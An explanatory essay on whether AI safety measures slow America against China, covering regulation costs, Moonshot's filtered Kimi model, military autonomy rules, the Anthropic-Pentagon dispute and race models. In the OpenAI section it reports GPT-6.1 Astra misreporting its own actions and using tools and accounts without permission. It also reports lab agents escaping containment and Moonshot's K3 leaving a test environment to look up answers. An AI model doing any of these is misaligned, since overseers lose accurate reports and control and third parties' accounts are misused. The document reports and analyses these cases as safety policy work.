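A delay of three to six days is short, and even if Alexander's estimate were five times too low, the delay would be at most a month. But his figure for training costs is shaky because he was guessing about a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and his other figures are percentages of that figure. If training really cost $2.5 billion, the same tests would add 1%, and the labs' tenfold allowance would bring the total to 10%.

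Alexander considers the possibility that he is off by a factor of ten, and that there will be ten such rules. He answers that chip sales to China matter far more, since they could cut the American advantage in compute to about twofold. That is a good reason to worry about chips first, but a 10% cost would still matter, because a country can get both policies wrong.

He also doubts that the rules would slow America down at all. Chips that report their location would make smuggling easier to stop. Visible caution in Washington might help people in China who are arguing for safeguards there. A small accident could cause a panic and much heavier regulation, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for air travel, so a light rule that prevents the accident may save time overall. He doesn't quantify most of these benefits.

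The estimate leaves out laws about how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, requires organisations such as schools and hospitals to assess every year whether their AI systems discriminate. Alexander thinks laws like this could hurt America more than safety rules do, because they affect thousands of small users and China hopes to win by using AI across its economy. Opponents of AI regulation often treat the two as one burden, but rules meant to prevent a hostile superintelligence don't need to cover organisations like hospitals.

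### Krishnan's reply

The essayist Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser) agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he objects that the calculation works only if safety staff can do their jobs without affecting anyone else's. In a real company, engineers have to wait for approvals, and every experiment takes a little longer to start.

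Krishnan gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department. He is sure that they slow the business down by much more than 2.5%, but admits that the company must think this worthwhile, since the lawyers also prevent expensive mistakes.

This is a fair objection, but Alexander had partly allowed for it. The labs' tenfold allowance was meant to cover complexity and delay, so the two men disagree about whether ten is enough. Neither has measurements to support his view. Alexander's figure comes from conversations, and Krishnan's example gives the size of a legal department but not how much it slows work.

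Friction would matter more than it appears to in the table, because it recurs. A more expensive training run sets a company back a few days, once. If approvals slow all of its research by 5%, it loses 18 days every year and is nearly two months behind after three years. Delays also set a company back much more than testing does. By Alexander's figures, OpenAI's two-week pause took more time than his whole package of rules would.

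Krishnan also objects that regulation tends to grow, and he too cites aviation after 2001 as a warning. He thinks extra security would help the American lead less than Alexander hopes, because the labs already guard weights worth billions of dollars and Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on theft. He also suspects that the young engineers the labs most want to hire would dislike more compliance work. A reader with many friends in the field replied that most of these friends want AI built with some care, and that many have chosen to work at Anthropic.

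Krishnan argues that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't make things up, so companies have to do this work anyway. If he is right, a law requiring it would barely slow them down, though it would also change little. The laws that matter would require work that companies under competitive pressure would otherwise skip, and those laws are the most likely to slow development. Krishnan doesn't oppose all of them. He wants people to debate particular rules instead of being for or against regulation in general.

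### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Alexander and Krishnan were both guessing in advance at the drawbacks of safety measures. Moonshot quantified one in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept the general programming material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

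On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%. Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 percentage points, or about a sixth of the possible improvement over K3.

The model is still very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Measuring exactly how much the filtering hurt performance would require a comparison with the unfiltered version. But the filtering can't have hurt it very much, since the model came within a point of one of the best American models.

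The gain in safety was modest too. The released model is far better at hacking than K3 was, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. A criminal could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which Constantin reports scores 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count. Mainly, Moonshot avoided publishing an open model that would have beaten DeepSeek's at hacking by almost five points.

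The cut also did little to weaken China. Moonshot had trained a stronger version for comparison, and the Chinese government could presumably ask for something similar. Leaving a dangerous skill out of a public release keeps it from strangers, including foreign ones, without taking it away from the developer's country. Chinese policy seems to be heading the same way. A week before the release, the government had proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws.

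### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI lost time by holding a model to its safety standard. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model sticks to what people want from it. It was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

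The improvement and the second fault may be closely related. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is useful when an agent is fixing a bug but dangerous when the agent lacks permission to continue. If persistence causes both the improvement and the fault, OpenAI couldn't fix the fault without risking some of the improvement, so making the model safer may reduce its performance as well as take time.

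Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made the public wait perhaps a month longer than planned for a better model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company said it would work on making later, more capable models safer. One of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in "AI #195".

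Withholding a model also slows research less than stopping its training. OpenAI could keep everything it had learned from building GPT-6.1, though it lost sales and the chance to learn from how customers used it. The decision may even have protected its lead slightly, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't query. OpenAI would have had some of these losses even without any concern about catastrophe, because few businesses want an agent that lies about its work, which is Krishnan's point about ordinary engineering.

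### Why a cheap measure can become expensive

How much progress a delay loses depends on how fast research is moving. If automation makes research ten times as fast, a two-week pause loses as much progress as a 20-week pause would have before.

Human checks also add a larger proportional delay as AI speeds up research. Suppose each improvement to a model takes nine days of research and one day of human checking. The check makes the cycle about 11% longer, which most companies could accept. If AI then does the research in 0.9 days but people still need a day for the check, the check more than doubles the cycle, from 0.9 days to 1.9. A rival with equally fast AI and no checks would make 19 improvements in the time the careful company made nine.

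The rule and the wages are the same in both cases. The check now slows the work more only because everything around it got faster. Alexander's estimate can't account for this because he treats safety as an addition to the price of a training run. He accepts that safety rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, but he is thinking of stricter rules, and the rule in this example doesn't change.

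How bad the problem gets depends on how much of the checking AI can also do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends four safeguards for companies whose agents do much of the research, and faster research would affect them very differently. One is to warn the government quickly about any catastrophic risk, which takes little effort at any research speed. Another is to detect agents that misuse the company's compute, for instance by starting their own training runs. Software can do this as fast as the agents work, but it uses compute, as with OpenAI's 20%. A third is better information security, and a company can make most of that investment in advance.

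The remaining safeguard is the difficult one because it requires developers to understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, even after AI has taken over the work. People can't read ten times as fast to keep up. They can have another AI system read for them and report the important parts, but then they still have to trust an AI system.

Krishnan says that if the first company to build superintelligence wins permanently, and the race is close, every month counts and a rule that noticeably slows research would be a disaster. He doesn't consider this the most likely future. He also doesn't discuss how faster research makes skipping safety checks riskier. When progress is ten times as fast, a month of checks holds back more progress, but skipping them lets through ten months' worth of new abilities that nobody has examined. A country deciding whether to keep the checks has to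 estimate both the delay and the risk.

### Publishing safety research that helps a rival

Publishing safety research doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. It takes very little time or compute, and it can prevent accidents everywhere. But a rival can read it too, and some findings that make AI safer also make it more capable.

Companies can share accident reports without giving up much competitive advantage. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its agents had escaped. In August, Moonshot's K3 also got out of a test environment, to look up a test's answers online, as Constantin mentions. An explanation of how one company's agents got out could help every other company close the same gap, and a rival would learn almost nothing from it about building a stronger model. Americans would benefit from better containment in Chinese labs, because an agent that escapes in Beijing can reach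 computers in California.

Training methods are a harder case because publishing them can help competitors. Suppose an American company discovers how to make a persistent agent stop and ask before it uses somebody's account. That is safety research, but it would also fix one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. If the method were published, a Chinese company could use it to sell a more dependable agent sooner. Krishnan wrote that Chinese products were worse than their underlying models, and that Western companies were better at the later stages of training that make a model pleasant to use. If he was right, publishing such a method would help Chinese companies where they were weakest.

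How much publishing a method reduces the American lead depends on who already has it. If a university discovers and publishes it, companies in both countries save the same amount of time, so the gap between them doesn't change. If the leading American company has been using it for months, publication helps only its rivals. Even then, the lead shrinks by no more than the time those rivals would otherwise have needed to find or steal the method. Alexander thinks most advances in one country reach the other quickly, so that time may be short.

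OpenAI helped rivals in another way by releasing a record of its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text. It hoped developers could use the scores to agree on when a model needs stronger safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the plan and adds that OpenAI considers its own earlier pause to have hurt its competitive position. The scores aren't enough to build a model, but a competitor can see from them how fast OpenAI is improving and may decide to hurry.

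A company could publish the test that exposes a fault but keep secret the training method that fixes it. Rivals would know what to look for but would have to find their own fix. This would protect more of the lead than publishing both. Until rivals found a fix, their agents would keep using other people's accounts without permission, including some Americans' accounts.

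## Military use: fast fielding against testing and human control

Safety measures can slow an army down both before and during a battle. Testing delays a new weapon's delivery to the troops, and human control slows its use. An opponent who skips the tests may have better weapons sooner, and one who lets machines decide when to fire may shoot first.

### What the American rules require

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot picked is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that hunts for any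 tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator chose a type of target rather than particular tanks.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that this wording is ambiguous and that the revision missed a chance to clarify it. The government had a reason to keep the phrase, which has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

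Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand what the weapon is doing and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for new instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them.

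Testing also has several stages. Engineers check that the hardware and software work as designed, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must then work in realistic tests against an enemy who tries to jam or fool it. After it enters service, testers check that each software change hasn't damaged a safety feature. If the algorithms change substantially, the senior officials must review the weapon again.

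Testing is slow because ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To be 95% sure that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, an army needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake. At 50 realistic trials a day, that takes two months. If the developer then replaces the AI model, those trials are only weak evidence about the new one. Simulations are much faster, and the directive encourages them, but they include only the enemy tricks that their programmers thought of.

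The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. It also exempts from these reviews weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles, not at people.

### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The strategy treats military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

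He didn't define alignment. Most readers will take the word in its usual AI sense, but the surrounding passage is about how quickly the department learns and deploys things, so he may have meant agreement between offices. If he meant AI alignment, he decided in advance which risk is larger for every system the department uses, from an office chatbot to an agent that helps plan an attack. Those systems can fail in very different ways, so one answer is unlikely to be right for all of them.

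Hegseth orders the department to give troops the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion when choosing suppliers. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to remove. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. One of the first seven projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

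A 30-day deadline is too short for the two months of trials in the example above. Much of the department's AI is for paperwork and analysis, where a month of checks may be plenty. But for weapons, the strategy is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so in principle the board could waive much of it.

The magazine Inkstick objected that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered officials to measure each system's effect on missions and to collect feedback from troops within days. Troops will soon report that a tool is clumsy, but their feedback is much less likely to reveal a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, or only when an enemy is interfering.

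Hegseth has a strong argument too, because delay can also kill soldiers. The Pentagon has historically taken a long time to approve weapons that shoot down drones, and Hegseth has tried to speed this up (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Troops under drone attack may be better off with an imperfect defence than with none. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, argued more generally that "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

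The push has continued since. In June, Trump ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

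### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon had already reduced its ability to oversee tests. Operational testing shows whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The armed services run these tests, and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them.

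On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review that found redundant work, not required by law, that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. The office had 94 staff. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025).

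A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The list of weapons programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cut and nearly four in January, even though the list was a third shorter.

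Staff at the testing office told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented faults. These staff may be biased because their office has lost half its people, but GAO itself found that the office could oversee less. GAO also agreed that the changes had streamlined some procedures. The cuts matter particularly for AI because its frequent updates require more testing. Cutting the office can get weapons to troops sooner if its reviews were causing delays, but it doesn't make the weapons work better.

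### What is known about China

China publishes much less about how it tests and approves weapons. Its military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps armies see, decide and strike faster.

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal weapons that operate without human control for their whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves abilities beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all these features to be banned, so the ban would not cover one with an off switch. China can therefore support a ban at the UN and still build most of the autonomous weapons it might want.

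Chinese experts share many of the worries of American testers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers doubted that their military had good enough data, testing or communications networks, and some questioned whether commanders could trust AI systems. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training or testing such systems.

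The Communist Party also has reason to distrust a weapon that chooses its own targets, because it insists on absolute control of the army. But the party has complained for years that some officers can't assess a situation or make decisions in battle, and it may see AI as a remedy. Journal articles are limited evidence of what the army will do. Still, if Chinese weapons need testing too, two months of American tests don't put China two months ahead unless China skips its own tests and its weapons work anyway.

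### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days. This caused a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

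*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different objections to fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's models weren't reliable enough to run them. He said the department had not accepted his offer to help make the models more reliable. His concern about surveillance was that AI could automatically combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anybody's life. More reliable models would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

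The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon's complaint was about who makes operational decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had already said that it never wanted a part in operational decisions and was asking only for its two exceptions.

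Even if neither side wanted fully autonomous weapons, compromise was difficult because "human involvement" can be minimal. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander who activates a swarm of drones has been involved, even if the drones then select every target themselves. Anthropic could reasonably call that swarm fully autonomous.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Fox News. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk", and three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The other dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes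 them largely from the later court opinion.

The government had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under one of them. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

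On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who could manipulate a product to stop it working, whatever their motives. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and, according to Bot Mutiny, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation.

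Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as ongoing in November, and Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. The exclusion remains in force for now. In September the Department of War was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

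The Pentagon's worry about depending on one supplier is legitimate. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could get people killed, and Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. But other developers' models can behave unexpectedly too. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If she is right, that is also a reason not to let such a model choose targets yet. Cutting off one of the strongest developers also conflicts with the department's goal of getting every new model within 30 days.

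Congress could write limits into law so that they wouldn't depend on a contract. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A law would bind all suppliers equally, so no company would lose a contract for insisting on the limits.

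### Does the faster side win?

The idea that quick decisions win battles is much older than AI. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, argued that a fighter pilot wins by observing, deciding and acting faster than his opponent, who is left reacting to a situation that has already changed. Military planners have since applied his argument to whole armies. An AI system that can search thousands of hours of drone video and suggest targets in seconds could give its side this advantage.

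The argument is most convincing for defence against missiles. A missile flying low over the sea at 300 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, only five can be approved in that time, and a sixth missile gets through however good the officer's judgement. An automatic system can fire at all six while the officer watches and stops it if something looks wrong, which is why the directive exempts such defences from senior review.

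A fast decision helps only if it is right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. An enemy can also use decoys to cause mistakes, and a system that fires instantly at every decoy will soon run out of missiles. Commanders who stop trusting a system may turn it off and lose the advantage of speed.

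An invented example illustrates the trade-off between speed and human control. Suppose an air-defence post faces 10 attacks in a month of war and sees 1,000 harmless objects, such as friendly drones and stray civilian aircraft. Its old warning system takes four minutes to reach a decision. A new one takes two minutes but raises ten times as many false alarms. The post could add a one-minute human check to the new system, which would bring the total to three minutes and catch eight out of ten false alarms. Each attack that gets through kills 20 people, and each mistaken shot kills five.

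| System | Time to decide | Attacks stopped | Mistaken shots | Deaths in a month of war | Deaths in a month of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 minutes | 6 of 10 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| New | 2 minutes | 9 of 10 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| New, with human check | 3 minutes | 8 of 10 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

In war, the new system saves lives even without the check, but adding the check saves more. In peacetime there are no attacks to stop, so the old system is best, and the unchecked new one kills ten times as many people. If each mistaken shot killed 50 people instead of five, the old system would be slightly better than the checked one even in war, with 130 deaths against 140 for the checked system and 520 for the unchecked one.

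A human check helps only if the operator examines each alarm. An operator who sees many alarms may start to approve them automatically, and the check would then delay every decision by a minute with no benefit. This is a good reason to train operators and limit false alarms.

The table also leaves out the enemy's response. A mistaken shot at a border may hit the other country's aircraft. If that country also has a fast system, the system detects a real attack and fires back, and the first country's system then detects a real attack too. A single error by one machine has then started fighting that neither government chose.

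Suppose each side's system has a 1% chance per day of firing on a false alarm. The chance that at least one fires during a 30-day crisis is then about 45%. If people on both sides catch nine out of ten of these alarms, the chance falls to about 6%. If only one side adds this human check, the chance is still about 28%, because the other side's false alarms are as likely as before to start the fighting.

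In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide whether the report was real. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a first strike to involve more missiles. People may keep making such judgments in the most dangerous case, nuclear weapons, since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control their use.

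A system that detects a launch sooner gives a leader more time to decide, as long as the government doesn't use the gain to fire sooner. The directive also gives people a chance to step in, by requiring a weapon to break off or ask for instructions when it can't finish its attack as planned. But it doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons, and two of those could exchange many attacks before anyone had read the first alert.

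## Why rivals cut safety when both would rather not

Caution is less useful when a rival doesn't share it. In the false-alarm example, human checks prevented far more accidental fighting when both sides used them. Two governments could both want that result and still end up with no checks, because neither wants to be the slower side. Rival AI developers can face the same problem. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, helps explain when this happens.

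### Pause or advance

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to pause or advance AI development, without knowing what the other will do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, scores the four possible outcomes for each country. The first number in each cell below is the American score and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
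| United States advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If China advances, the United States gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. It does better by advancing in both cases, and so does China. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise. An agreement therefore needs monitoring or some other way to make cheating unattractive.

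Each score is the value a country can expect to keep, minus the cost of its choice. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control, meaning the power that comes with the best AI, at 4. A country that advances alone gets all of the control. Otherwise the two countries share it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore has an 80% chance of keeping 5 points, worth 4 on average, and scores 3.2 after subtracting the cost. Gan admits that no evidence supports the values of 1 and 4, so the scores only illustrate the logic.

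The result is sensitive to the 20% figure. Two countries racing may well be more dangerous than one, because competition makes both hurry, but a single reckless lab can also lose control of its AI. If the chance of catastrophe from a one-sided advance were 36% (an invented figure, not Gan's), the same formula would lower the score for advancing alone to 2.4 and the score for waiting while the rival advances to 0.44. The other two scores would stay the same.

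Now neither country gains by cheating on a rival that pauses, because cheating yields 2.4 and pausing yields 2.5. But a country that expects its rival to advance should still advance, because advancing yields 1.0 and pausing yields only 0.44. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. With Gan's other numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game once the risk of a one-sided advance passes 34%.

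Even in a trust game, a country may need to be very sure its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. If the risk is 36%, it needs to be about 85% sure. If the risk is 40%, the highest that fits Gan's assumptions, being 67% sure is enough.

Other researchers have found the same change from temptation to trust. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, according to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the advantage of winning can range from nothing to total domination.

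Governments act on the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk is. An official who thinks fears of losing control of AI are a hoax is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if better information would turn the dilemma into a trust game. For it to become a trust game, both governments must believe in the danger, and each must know that the other does.

Reassuring a rival is hard because of the security dilemma, in which the steps a country takes to protect itself can provoke a response that leaves both countries worse off. During a pause in AI development, for example, Washington might keep building data centres so that it could restart quickly if China cheated. To Beijing, those data centres would look like preparations for cheating. China might then build more of its own, which would seem to confirm Washington's fears.

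### Cutting safety a little at a time

Developers often decide whether to test for another month, but rarely face a choice as stark as pausing or advancing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up if each could choose any level.

In the model, each team receives a random level of capability, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

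A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the follower's. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, and the limit takes three steps to find:

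1. To win, the follower must set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower wins with a safety of just under *s* − 0.3, and that is also what it can expect to get.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − enmity).
3. Undercutting the leader is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than 0.3 divided by the enmity.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the leader in this example can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe.

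Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in this calculation it is the follower's enmity that limits the leader's caution. If the United States is ahead, it can take more precautions when Beijing is less afraid of an American victory. Speeches about American dominance add to that fear, so they make it harder for the United States to be careful.

Information has a stranger effect. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

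| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In all three columns, risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team hesitates to cut safety, because it might have won anyway and would then have taken the extra risk for nothing. A team that knows it is weak knows it has to take more risk to have a chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

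The chance of disaster also depends on how much a team gains by skimping on safety. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, cutting safety would matter less relative to skill, and the 67% chance of disaster for two hostile teams with public capabilities would fall to 42%. This is a good reason to make safety measures that slow development less. They protect the developer that uses them, and its rivals gain less by skipping them.

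The model is very simple. The teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, an AI agent could escape from a lab that was months behind.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied similar questions for countries in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. As Gan describes their work, they compare countries' safety choices under different assumptions about what each knows of the other's capabilities, and examine how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk. Estimates of the American lead are rough, and exaggerating a rival's progress can be dangerous even if the rival does nothing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1 and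 cuts its safety to match, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%.

### Racing ahead of safety research

AI developers can change their pace over time and respond to what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete halt to full speed. Safety research raises the level of AI that people can handle, but at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below this level. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

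Both firms could pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold, or both could race and get further and further ahead of it. Which of these is stable depends on the hazard, the chance per month of disaster.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm at full speed takes one step forward a month, and the safety threshold rises half a step a month. Each step raises a firm's profits by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%. For simplicity, the hazard is the same however far the firms are above the threshold.

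- **Below 0.5% a month, the firms race.** Racing gains each firm an extra half step a month. If both race, each firm's profits grow by an extra 1% from its own progress and lose 0.5% to its rival's, so both gain 0.5% a month. This is more than the hazard takes away, so pacing can't last.
- **Between 0.5% and 1%, racing and pacing are both stable.** Both firms would rather pace together, but a firm whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too.
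- **Above 1%, only pacing is stable.** A firm that is slightly ahead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does, because the danger outweighs the 1% that it gains from racing.

In the middle range, rivals face the same trust game, but played over time. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead tries pacing against a rival that always races. The leading firm earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race.

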